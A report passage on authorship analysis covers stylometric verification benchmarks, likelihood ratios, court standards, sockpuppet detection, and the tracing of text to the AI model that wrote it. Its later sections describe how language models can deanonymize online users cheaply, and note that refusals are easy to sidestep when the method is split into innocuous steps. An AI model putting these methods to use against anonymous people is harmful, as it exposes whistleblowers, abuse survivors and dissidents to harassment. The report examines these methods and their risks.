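| Forum posts | 173 words | 0.78 | 0.74 |

On evenly split pairs like these, an F1 of 0.78 means roughly 22 in 100 answers were wrong. The moderator is therefore working with the hardest of the three genres.

Stories are more than seven times as long as reviews, yet they were harder to verify. This may be because reviewers write as themselves, whereas stories also contain the voices of a narrator and characters. To check that genre was responsible, the team repeated the test with every text at 500 words, joining short texts by the same author and cutting long ones. They also reduced each dataset to 3,640 pairs. Reviews were still the easiest to verify. The embedding model now came first on reviews and stories, and the feature classifier came first on forum posts, though neither was significantly better than the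 best version of Gemma. Gemma's advantage in the main test seems to depend on having many training pairs, which a forum moderator is unlikely to have.

Scores drop when a model is used on a different genre from the one it was trained on. Gemma's score on reviews was about 0.2 lower when the team trained it on stories or forum posts instead. Training on a mixture of genres helped a great deal, and that model scored 0.77 on pairs of a review and a forum post. With the smaller datasets, however, the best scores on all cross-genre pairs fell to 0.67 or 0.68.

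To find out which habits survive a change of genre, the team gave each of the classifier's features a stability score:

stability = 1 − (variation within one author across genres ÷ variation between authors)

A positive score means the feature differs more between people than between one person's genres. About 80% of the features had positive scores, with an average of 0.22. Repeated exclamation marks were among the most stable features. Message length and the word pair "als er" ("than he" or "when he") were among the least stable, so even function words can shift with genre.

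Length still matters within a genre. Wang's rule of thumb for English is several thousand words of known writing and at least several hundred words of disputed text. If posts on the moderator's forum average 50 words, her sixty posts from one account and forty from the other come to about 3,000 and 2,000 words, which is enough to try, but a single post would be too short. AVShift's forum score came from comparing single posts, so pooling each account's posts might give better results, though the benchmark did not test samples that large.

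### The effect of time

People's writing also changes as they get older. Kiefer and colleagues sorted pairs of texts into ten groups by the time between them, from under a year to nine to ten years. The F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.69 for reviews and from 0.76 to 0.68 for forum posts, perhaps because forum posts started lower. The review test had only 446 pairs per group, so each of its scores could be off by up to about 0.04, but scores declined steadily in all three genres and had already dropped noticeably after the first year.

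Some of this may reflect changing interests as well as changing style. The team took each author's reviews from different stories but did not remove topical vocabulary. Someone who posts two reviews in the same month may well be reading about the same characters, which would make the reviews easier to match.

Harbourlight and mk1974 posted during the same month, so the moderator can ignore this problem when comparing them. She would have to account for it if she compared Harbourlight with a member she banned in 2017.

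### Before and after ChatGPT

The collection also covers the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022. Kiefer and colleagues divided the texts into four periods (2004–2010, 2011–2016, 2017–2022 and 2023–2025), trained Gemma on three of them and tested it on the fourth. The last period was the hardest only for forum posts. It should have been the hardest for reviews and stories too if AI assistance had made people's styles harder to tell apart. Reviews were easiest in 2023–2025, at 0.89, and stories were hardest in 2011–2016. They concluded that there was no measurable AI-era shift, and that differences in length, topic or sampling probably explain the variation.

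This is good evidence that verification did not collapse on this site once chatbots became common, but weak evidence about the effect of AI assistance, because nobody knows which texts had any. Suppose members wrote one text in twenty with a chatbot, and Gemma did no better than chance on pairs that included one. About one pair in ten would include such a text, and an F1 of 0.85 would fall to about 0.82. Periods before ChatGPT also differed significantly from one another, and differences like those could hide a drop that small.

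Both texts in each pair also came from the same period, so the test did not cover someone who wrote unaided in 2020 and with a chatbot in 2024, the case where a change of style should be most visible. Kiefer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that AI assistance makes different authors' writing more alike and so increases false positives. They recommend repeating the test on texts with known amounts of AI help.

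### Other languages and platforms

The team also ran its methods on CrossNews, an English benchmark of news articles and tweets by the same journalists. The scores were higher than in German, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute this to the language. Fine-tuned Gemma reached 0.90 on pairs of tweets and 0.87 on pairs of an article and a tweet, and the embedding model reached 0.88 on pairs of articles. An earlier method that prompted a Llama 3 model without fine-tuning had scored 0.79 on pairs of tweets but only 0.40 on the mixed pairs.

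Iakovlev and Littvay studied formal documents using character 3-grams and Burrows's Delta. They found that a named analyst's report for the US Congress resembled that analyst's reports on other topics (average similarity 0.83) more than other analysts' reports on the same topic (0.72). They could also clearly distinguish the staff who wrote Hungarian ombudsman reports. But when the American collection mixed long and short report formats, some analysts' work split into two or more clusters, so an investigator without the names might have counted one person as several.

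The methods could not identify individual speechwriters in scripted political speeches, probably because editing had made their styles more alike. Failing to link two texts is therefore weak evidence that they have different authors if the texts differ in format or have been edited.

### Likelihood ratios and prior odds

An F1 score summarises errors over many pairs, but the moderator has to decide about one pair. For that she needs a likelihood ratio:

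likelihood ratio = P(evidence if one person wrote both) ÷ P(evidence if different people did)

Suppose 40% of same-author pairs on her forum are at least as alike as Harbourlight and mk1974, but only 0.2% of different-author pairs are. If the evidence is that two accounts are at least this alike, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.002, or 200. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) calls the top of the ratio similarity and the bottom typicality. Two posts can be very similar and still give a ratio near 1 if most people on the forum write that way.

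A ratio of 200 does not mean that the accounts are 200 times as likely to share a writer as not. That depends also on how likely a shared writer was before anyone compared the posts. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the moderator starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that mk1974's writer is also behind Harbourlight. The prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 200 gives odds of 200 to 999, or a probability of 200 ÷ 1,199, about 17%.

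If one of 1,000 equally likely suspects is the writer, a test that always flags the writer but also flags one innocent person in 200 will flag about five of the other 999. mk1974 is then one of about six people flagged, so the chance that mk1974 is the writer is about one in six.

The same evidence can be convincing with a different starting point:

| Probability before comparing the posts | After a ratio of 200 | After a ratio of 8 |
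|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 7% |
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 47% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% | 89% |

The last column shows roughly how likely a plain "same author" answer is to be right, using the best method in AVShift's easiest genre. If an F1 of 0.89 means 89% recall and an 11% false positive rate, the method gives that answer about eight times as often for same-author pairs as for different-author pairs. The benchmark's pairs had even odds of sharing an author, as in the bottom row. A moderator who picks two accounts at random from 3,000 faces odds much closer to those in the top row, where a "same author" answer from a method with 89% accuracy is almost certainly wrong.

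Her prior should reflect everything she knows apart from the writing, such as when the accounts joined. She should not count the same fact twice. If she chose this pair because the posts sounded alike, that impression is already part of the stylistic evidence and can't also raise the prior.

Mistaking the likelihood ratio for the odds of shared authorship is the prosecutor's fallacy. To prevent it, *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, suggests including wording in expert reports to explain that findings can be more probable under one account of events without that account being the more likely one. The judge or jury, who have heard the rest of the evidence, must decide which account is true.

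### Calibration

The usual way to turn a method's score into a likelihood ratio is logistic regression, which fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(likelihood ratio) = α + β × score

A program finds the values of α and β that best fit a set of pairs with known answers, giving the same total weight to same-author and different-author pairs. Suppose the moderator does this for the impostors method and gets α = −6 and β = 12. Harbourlight and mk1974 scored 0.72, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is −6 + 12 × 0.72 = 2.64, and the ratio is about 14. A score of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, which favours neither answer. A score of 0.3 gives about 11 to 1 in favour of different authors.

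Barlow and colleagues compare a badly calibrated method to a weather forecaster who is too confident, so that it rains on only 60% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Forensic researchers check for this on a further set of pairs, using a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

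Cllr penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A same-author pair receives a penalty of 0.014 if its likelihood ratio is 100 but 6.7 if its ratio is 1/100. Lower values are better, and a method that always gives a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of exactly 1. Barlow and colleagues note that nobody has established what counts as a good value.

Ghatpande and colleagues tested verification on a realistic amount of text, two posts of about 1,000 characters from each of 2,287 Japanese bloggers. They combined five sets of stylistic features with two embedding models. Their best combination had a Cllr of 0.325, about the same as a method that always favored the right answer with a likelihood ratio of 4. Some individual results were much stronger or weaker, but the average suggests that a single blog post usually gives modest evidence. Combining methods helped because each picked up something different. The moderator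 can't simply multiply the ratios from several methods, though, because they partly measure the same habits. Logistic regression can learn how much weight to give each one.

The pairs used for calibration should resemble the case, but Barlow and colleagues point out that there is no clear rule for how close the resemblance must be. For a threatening letter, comparable texts may be rare or unavailable. The analyst also has to choose how to build the different-author pairs. Pairing the disputed text with texts by random writers can give systematically different ratios from pairing the suspect's known writing with those texts, and there is little research on which is better for authorship analysis.

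The moderator could again get same-author pairs by splitting each member's posts into halves. But someone running two accounts may try to make them sound different, which a member posting under one name has no reason to do. Calibrating on split accounts could therefore make a low score look like stronger evidence of two writers than it is.

### The Starbuck case

Much forensic work still depends on a linguist reading closely and noticing a pattern. After Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, he emailed her family and friends in her name, for almost three years according to Zeng and Nini. The linguists on the case had undisputed emails from both Jamie and Debbie to compare with the suspicious ones.

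Roemling and Grieve (2024), in *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, describe how semicolons helped to expose Jamie. He rarely used them in his own emails, while Debbie used them often. The disputed emails had even more than Debbie's, so the rate alone pointed to her. But their grammatical positions matched Jamie's usage rather than Debbie's. The linguists concluded that he had noticed how often she used semicolons and exaggerated it, but hadn't noticed how she used them.

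A linguist who already suspects the husband might easily see his habits in the emails. In *The Starbuck Case* (2022), Tim Grant and Jack Grieve, who analysed the emails, report that they tried to limit this risk by restricting which texts Grieve received during his analysis and having Grant write the expert report. They think such measures can reduce unconscious bias but perhaps never remove it.

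The case shows that close reading can catch something a simple count would miss, but it does not give an error rate for that kind of reading. It also helped that the main question was which of two known people had written the emails. Zeng and Nini list three other British murders, those of Danielle Jones, Jenny Nicholl and Amanda Birks, in which the killer sent messages from the victim's phone. Investigators could focus on a few people in those cases too, but the moderator has no such short list for Harbourlight.

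Style can also help confirm a suspect whom investigators found another way. An FBI profiler noticed the unusual phrase "you can't eat your cake and have it too" in the Unabomber's manifesto (Selznick, 2025, *Forensic Linguistics*). A similar phrase appeared in papers that Theodore Kaczynski's brother had given to the FBI. Most people put "have" first, so the match was much stronger evidence than a shared common phrase would have been.

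### Courts in the United States

American courts have mostly admitted authorship evidence but have often limited what the expert may conclude. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge let an FBI profiler point out similarities between the known and disputed writings but not say who the author was. Selznick found six later rulings in which judges generally accepted the field. An Illinois court in *People v. Coleman* (2014) set the same limit as *Van Wyk*. A federal court in *Kleiman v. Wright* (2020) went further and let a linguist testify that the documents probably shared an author. In two California cases, linguists testified that a particular person had not, or probably had not, written a text. This record is partial because much testimony never leads to a published opinion.

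Federal courts and most states apply the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993 or something similar. It directs judges to consider:

- whether anyone has tested the method
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control its use
- whether the relevant scientists widely accept it

In *Kumho Tire* (1999) the Court extended the judge's duty to check reliability so that it covers all expert evidence, and made the list of factors flexible. Some states, including Illinois and New York, still use the older *Frye* test, which requires only that the method be generally accepted in its field.

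Selznick argues that courts should apply the *Daubert* factors to computational methods and the more flexible approach to close reading. That fits how the two kinds of expert work, but close reading, for which experts often can't give an error rate, would then face a looser test than computational methods, for which they can. A computational expert would still need an error rate for conditions that match the case. AVShift's best figure for reviews written within a year of each other would be misleading in a case about reviews written nine years apart. Grant has proposed validating the procedure for answering a particular kind of case question, which would address this problem more directly than one overall accuracy figure.

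Since 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has stated explicitly that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. How strictly courts will enforce this is still in dispute. In September 2026, the maker of Tylenol and several retailers asked for a rehearing in a case about autism and ADHD, arguing that a federal appeals panel had "effectively nullified" the 2023 amendments (Mealey's *Daubert*, 2026). The same rule governs linguists who testify as experts in federal court.

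### Courts in the United Kingdom

Morton, Chiang and Coulthard write in *Forensic Linguistics in the United Kingdom* that a British case is unlikely to succeed or fail on linguistic evidence alone. But such evidence has been useful in investigations and as part of a wider case. For example, Coulthard's analysis of disputed confessions contributed to the 1991 appeal that freed the Birmingham Six, who had been convicted over two pub bombings.

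In England and Wales, expert opinion is admissible in criminal trials if it is relevant and reliable enough, the witness is competent, and it gives the court information likely to be outside its own knowledge. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that challenges to an expert's competence rarely succeed when the witness has relevant formal qualifications, so for a qualified linguist with a new method, reliability matters more than competence. The expert must also give the jury what it needs to test the conclusion, which is easier with a list of telling phrases than with the output of a neural network.

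The 2026 guidance from the Forensic Science Regulator covers forensic science in general and prefers a numerical likelihood ratio where there are enough data. How precisely the expert should state it depends on where the probabilities came from:

| Basis for the probabilities | How to report the strength of evidence |
|---|---|
| A dataset of sufficient relevance, quality and size | A number, such as 14 or 200 |
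| Structured data with limits, open to inspection by another expert | A range, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", with a verbal equivalent |
| The expert's experience only | Words alone, with a warning that other experts may differ |

Few authorship cases are likely to meet the first standard, because matching texts for calibration are hard to find. Under these rules, the moderator's ratio of 14, which came from her own small set of forum posts, would become "between ten and one hundred". The semicolon evidence against Jamie Starbuck would probably belong in the bottom row, unless someone had measured how often other people place semicolons as he did.

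Under the guidance, experts should also treat where a trace came from and what somebody did as separate questions. A strong match in writing style is therefore evidence about who composed a message, but it doesn't establish who sent it.

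## How are accounts run by people linked through their writing?

The moderator compared two accounts because she already suspected them. In a search of a whole platform, the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of accounts.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts. A hundred operators run ten accounts each, typing all the posts themselves, and the other 9,000 accounts belong to 9,000 different people. The number of pairs is:

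10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000

Each operator's ten accounts form 45 pairs, so 4,500 pairs are true links and the other 49,990,500 are not. A method with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would report 3,600 true links and about 50,000 false ones, so only about 7% of its reported links would be true. The table shows how precision changes with the false positive rate if recall stays at 80%:

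| False positive rate | True links reported | False links reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,600 | 499,905 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 3,600 | 49,991 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 3,600 | 4,999 | 42% |
| 0.0008% | 3,600 | 400 | 90% |

Reaching 90% precision therefore takes a false positive rate of about 8 in a million. Reaching that precision is harder in practice than the table suggests, because a threshold strict enough to remove the false links would also remove some true links.

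The prior odds that a random pair is a match are about 1 to 11,100, so raising them to 9 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. The best method on AVShift's easiest genre reached a ratio of about 8.

Investigators usually want groups of accounts, and groups are less reliable than pairs. If they treat every chain of links as one operator's accounts, a single false link adds an account that belongs to someone else. Even at 90% precision, 400 false links scattered at random would put outside accounts in about 55 of the 100 operators' groups.

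Comparing fewer accounts greatly improves precision. Suppose joining dates narrow the search to 200 accounts, including all those run by ten operators. These accounts form 19,900 pairs, of which 450 are true links. The method with a false positive rate of 0.1% would report 360 true links and about 19 false ones, for a precision of 95%.

### Underground forums

*Doppelgänger Finder* (Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, 2014) applied an all-pairs search to leaked databases from underground forums, where members traded stolen card details, hacked accounts and spam services. The forums prohibited duplicate accounts, but many members had them. Some had returned after a ban, and some used a second account to fake demand for their goods. Others built up an account's reputation to sell it, so an account's writer can change.

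Researchers had mostly tested linking methods by splitting one person's posts in two and checking whether the method could rejoin them. Afroz and colleagues found that these methods did worse on accounts that people had kept separate themselves. Their own method trains a classifier on every member except one, A, and then gives it A's posts. The classifier can only attribute the posts to other members, and if A also writes as B, it should often attribute them to B. The method repeats this with B left out, then multiplies the probability that A's posts are attributed to B by the probability that B's posts are attributed to A.

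To find pairs of accounts known to belong to the same person, the team looked for email addresses used on both Carders and L33tCrew, two German-language forums. This gave 179 accounts with enough text, including 28 true pairs. The method found 23 of the pairs and reported four false ones, for a precision of 85% and a recall of 82%.

Those four errors came from about 15,900 pairs with different writers, a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 4,000. At that rate, a search of 10,000 accounts would produce about 12,600 false links, and precision would fall to about 23%. Afroz and colleagues reported precision and recall for this reason. Their test may also have been easier than a real search, because someone who reuses an email address isn't trying very hard to hide the connection between two accounts.

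They then searched Carders for duplicate accounts that nobody had identified. They read the messages and account details of the 21 highest-scoring pairs, looking for evidence such as a shared contact number. All of the top 12 were true or probably true. Of the next nine, one was true, two were unclear and six were false or probably false. One of the false pairs consisted of two business partners who used each other's accounts, and the forum had already warned them for sharing a computer. The results support using the scores to decide which pairs a person should read first, but they can't show how many duplicates the method missed, because the team examined only three low-scoring pairs.

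The method also needed about 4,500 words from each account. Private messages gave better results than public posts, but only 221 of Carders' 8,425 registered users had written that much in them. *Hi Doppelgänger* (Pennekamp, Henze and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to short comments on three news sites. It described the results as promising and reported preliminary signs of real duplicate accounts.

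Searching across platforms is even harder. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, found that the best methods chose the right author from a set of suspects 83.5% of the time when all the texts came from one platform, but only 34.3% when they came from different platforms.

### Wikipedia and the dark web

Wikipedia has a formal process for investigating sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that somebody uses to deceive others, for instance by voting twice. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (Solorio, Hasan and Mizan, 2013) describes the process. An editor files a complaint with evidence such as which articles the accounts edited, when they were active and how they voted. An administrator then compares the accounts' behaviour and writing. If the behavioural evidence is strong but the case needs more evidence, a "checkuser", an editor with access to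 private data, can look at the accounts' IP addresses. Similar writing can therefore affect whose private data Wikipedia examines.

Solorio and colleagues collected 623 cases, of which Wikipedia had confirmed 305. In one confirmed case, both accounts left out the space after a full stop. A classifier trained on differences between the two editors' comments reached an F1 score of 73%. That score is hard to interpret, partly because administrators had used writing style in reaching some of their verdicts, so the classifier may partly have learned to reproduce their judgments. Also, 213 of the 318 negative cases were pairs of editors nobody had accused, and these were probably easier to tell apart than innocent editors who had aroused suspicion.

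Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, gathered a much larger set of 23,610 investigations and trained a model on 12,194 of them to adapt quickly to new cases. In each of 1,355 test cases, the model adapted to the most active account in the group, then tried to distinguish the other accounts' edits from those of uninvolved people. It used only the article title and the short note describing each edit, and almost a quarter of the notes were blank.

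Precision was 69% and recall 71%. Without the practice cases, the same model had similar recall but only 60% precision, so the practice mainly reduced false accusations. About one edit in three in the data came from a sockpuppet. The proportion on Wikipedia as a whole is far lower, so precision there would be too. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their method can't replace human-led investigations, but could add evidence to an open case or suggest accounts to examine.

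Police have a similar problem on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. For *VeriDark*, Manolache, Brad and colleagues (2022) assembled more than five million pairs of posts from the forums of two illegal marketplaces, Silk Road and Agora, and from a Reddit forum about such markets. The posts averaged 135 words, and the test used only people whose posts were not in the training data. The best F1 score from models trained and tested on the same forum was 0.85, on Agora. A model trained on fan fiction did worse on Agora, averaging 68 across four accuracy measures, compared with 87 for a model trained on Agora itself.

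Half the pairs in VeriDark had the same author. If an F1 of 0.85 corresponds to a false positive rate of about 15%, the same model would produce around 7.5 million false links when comparing every pair of 10,000 accounts. Pooling each account's posts would help, but it would need to cut the false positive rate by a factor of almost 20,000 to reach 90% precision.

### Linking by what people disclose

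People also reveal facts about themselves, and these can identify a writer far more precisely than style can. Someone who never gives a name but mentions a rare job, a small home town and a former employer may be the only person who fits all three.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can use such details. Most of the tests either used people whose identity was already public or split one person's posts into two artificial accounts, so the team knew the right answers without exposing anyone. One test used people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The team removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News side, then checked whether a model could still match the accounts.

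| Task | Candidates | Recall with language models | Recall with an older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify 338 Hacker News users by searching the web | Anyone online | 67% at 90% precision | Not tested |
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45.1% at 99% precision | 0.1% |
| Match posts in Reddit's main film forum to posts in smaller film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% at 99% precision | 0% |
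| Match earlier and later Reddit comments, at least a year apart | 10,000 | About a third at 99% precision | Close to 0% |

In the web search, the system named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. The older method adapts one that matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public IMDb profiles. It needs information in fixed categories, such as ratings or job titles, whereas language models can work from ordinary posts.

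Most of this success has little to do with style. The LinkedIn profiles contained mainly jobs and schools, which leave almost no writing style to compare. In the film test, the models saw only people's opinions of films. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for people who had discussed one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more. Lermen and colleagues point out that their method's main evidence is shared subject matter, which stylometry tries to control for.

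Matching accounts by facts can also achieve a lower error rate than matching by style has. Matching 987 profiles against 89,000 accounts involves about 88 million pairs. With 45.1% recall and 99% precision, the system gave about 450 answers, four or five of them wrong. That is about one false link in 20 million pairs, far below the 8 in a million that the 10,000-account platform needs. However, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who link their accounts openly probably disclose more than people who are trying to hide. An operator who invents a different life for each account would leave fewer true facts to match.

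News articles are a useful contrast because reporters seldom write about themselves. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, gave the model GPT-4.1 measurements of style and a web search tool, and asked it who had written articles with the byline removed. With only these, it never identified the right author, and its list of 20 possible authors included the right one only 1.2% of the time. That share rose to 78.1% when the researchers first supplied a database of journalists and their earlier articles. Finding candidates was evidently a bigger obstacle than comparing their styles with the text. However, GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models can name many writers without a database.

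### More candidates and fewer true matches

Lermen and colleagues also tested how the number of candidates affected their results. At 90% precision, the system matched 68% of LinkedIn profiles when there were 1,000 candidate Hacker News accounts and 55% when there were 89,000. If the trend continued, it would match about 45% with a million accounts. People who have disclosed a lot therefore get less protection from a larger crowd than one might expect.

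Another difficulty is that the person may not be among the candidates. Every LinkedIn profile in the test had a matching Hacker News account, but most people in the world have none. If a share π of the people in a search have a match, then:

precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here R is recall, W is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong account, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it picks any account. Suppose R is 45% and both W and F are 0.5%. Precision is then 99% if everyone has a match, but 47% if one person in 100 does.

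To estimate F, the team returned to the Reddit comments from different years and added 5,000 people who had no match. They report that a simpler version of the system could find at least 9% of true matches at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This figure is much less reliable than the others. When matches are this rare, 90% precision requires F to be about one in a million. A single wrong answer among the 5,000 people would put F at one in 5,000 and reduce precision to about 4%. The estimate must therefore come from a threshold at which the system happened to make no such errors, and 5,000 people are too few to show that the true rate is one in a million. Lermen and colleagues also say that their estimates vary widely when matches are rare.

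### Naming the writer of a single text

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each model one text by a person and asked who wrote it. The models had no candidate list, web search or other sample of the author's writing, so they could rely only on what they had learned in training. The study also asked models to name the AI developer behind a text.

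One test used 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Only one member of the team, who had helped run the conference, handled the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five models tested, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It did not have a list of the 3,342 possible reviewers, most of whom were presumably researchers with published work.

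In another test, the models had to give the username behind a Reddit comment. The team used only comments posted after the models' training data ended. Fable 5.2 was right for 31% of comments overall, but its accuracy depended heavily on how much the user had posted in the same forum during the previous year:

| Posts and comments in the previous year | Comments with the right username |
|---|---|
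| None | 2% |
| 1 to 50 | 13% |
| More than 500 | 69% |

Fable 5.2 could not have memorised these comments, but it had probably seen a lot of the active users' earlier writing. It also did much better in some forums than others, naming the user for 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI developers may include more programming discussions in their training data.

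They could not inspect that data, so they asked the models to rate their familiarity with each person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and none of those by people it rated 0. More computation helped most for people with ratings in between. Among Reddit users it rated as slightly familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. With more computation, a model may therefore identify more people even without new training data.

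It is hard to say how much of this is recognition of style. Among 1,559 public peer reviews from journals, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the rest, so self-citation explains only a minority of the successes. In a smaller test on 34 new research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 could name an author for 12% from topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Subject knowledge clearly accounts for much of that. Wording matters too, because accuracy on a set of private peer reviews fell from about 41% to 15% when another model paraphrased them, although the paraphrase may also have blurred some revealing details.

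The models were more often right when they were more confident. On the publicly available texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those answers were right. If an investigator kept only those answers, about one in eight would still name the wrong person.

This method has a serious gap for the moderator, because Harbourlight and mk1974 are each only a month old and a model is unlikely to be able to identify either of them. It might identify a writer who posts heavily elsewhere, but in the Reddit test only the account that had posted the comment counted as a right answer. The test therefore did not show whether a model can link a new account to the same person's older one.

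### The cost to people who rely on anonymity

According to Wang, researchers first warned in 2000 that stylometry could threaten online anonymity. Those at risk are often ordinary people. *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014) gives the example of a merchant who takes offence at some reviews and looks for the reviewer's other accounts in order to harass them. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) describes a scenario in which an abusive employer uses writing style to find out who posted an anonymous complaint. Desai and colleagues also list whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse among those at risk.

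A second account can also be legitimate. Raszewski and De Kock note that some Wikipedia editors use one for safety when they work on politically contentious articles. They trained their model only on malicious accounts, but it could also expose harmless ones, because the signs of a shared writer are the same in both cases.

But linking accounts can also protect people from deception and abuse. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* reports that researchers helped resolve a case of cyberbullying by linking a troll's profile to the person's real one. Wikipedia's editors need a way to stop one person with several accounts from posing as a majority, and the police have good reason to follow a seller of stolen cards from one forum to another.

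The people easiest to identify are often not the ones investigators most want to find. Style matching needs thousands of words, fact matching needs personal details, and naming from memory needs a long public record. A forum member with ten years of posts provides all three, while somebody who opens a new account for each quarrel and says nothing true about themselves provides very little. A search of everyone's writing would therefore expose many prolific, harmless users and miss many careful operators.

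Accuracy also matters less to a harasser, who may be content with a likely name, than to a moderator trying to avoid banning the wrong member. Lermen and colleagues spent between one and four dollars per profile in their web searches, for work that they say could take a person hours. At that price, a stalker can afford to try the method, and a government could use it on thousands of dissidents.

Potential victims can do little about writing already public. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them. Developers could train models to refuse, but refusals are inconsistent. When Desai and colleagues used Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's coding tool, it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with only 14 through a direct software connection. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can solve the problem, because each step of their method looks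 like ordinary summarising or searching. They suggest that platforms limit bulk access to posts, which would make mass searches harder but wouldn't stop anyone from pasting a single comment into a chatbot.

Investigators can use these methods most safely to test a specific suspicion that rests on other evidence. This exposes fewer people and makes a reported link much more likely to be true, as the example of 200 accounts shows.

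## Can a text be traced to the model that wrote it?

The moderator first has to establish that an AI model wrote Harbourlight's posts. If one did, their style may point to a particular model before it points to any person.

The best detectors now make few mistakes on text that is entirely human or entirely AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI versions of them by four models. The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged none of the novel excerpts and 0.75% of the restaurant reviews, its worst genre. It missed at most 2% of the AI texts for any combination of genre and model. Its rival GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%, while an older open-source classifier flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. Jabarian and Imas set each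 detector's threshold using the same passages, which makes all of these figures look better than they should. In November 2026, Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, reported that its version 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 English documents by people. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, and each caught 97% of fully AI texts. When a model had written up or polished a person's ideas, Carbon recognised the AI wording in only 81% of the texts. Short texts are also harder to classify. In the 2025 test, most of the highest error rates for Pangram and GPTZero came from reviews, which at around 80 words were the most similar to forum posts.

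### Training a classifier on several models

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, using 10,000 to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it. The classifier correctly identified the source model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% for guessing. Because the prompts were the same, it couldn't rely on differences in topic between the models.

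The classifier has two parts. A language model adapted for the purpose turns each response into an embedding, and a final layer uses that to compute a score for each candidate. The program then converts the five scores, z₁ to z₅, into probabilities:

P(model k wrote the text) = e^(zₖ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z₅))

Suppose a response by Claude scores 2 for Claude, 1 for GPT-4o and 0 for each of the others. The five terms are 7.39, 2.72, 1, 1 and 1, so Claude's probability is 7.39 ÷ 13.11, or 0.56. Training adjusts both parts of the classifier to raise the probability of the correct model for each of the 50,000 training responses. Like other closed-set methods, the classifier would give one of the five names even to a text by a sixth model or a person.

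### Where the difference lies

To find out what sets the models apart, Sun and colleagues altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full response | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with "xxx" in place of the text | 73.1% |
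| First token only | About 50% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys the grammar and the argument but leaves the word counts intact. Since accuracy stayed close to 90%, much of the difference between models must lie in which words each one uses and how often. The models differ in their use of function words, the kind that distinguished Hamilton's writing from Madison's. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other models. They also differ in their stock phrases, such as ChatGPT's "certainly" and "overall" or Claude's "according to" and "based on". A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs was right 85.5% of the time.

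The first token of a reply identifies the source model surprisingly well because chat models tend to open their replies in set ways. This clue is less useful on a forum, where a post starting with "Certainly!" would look odd and an operator could easily delete the word.

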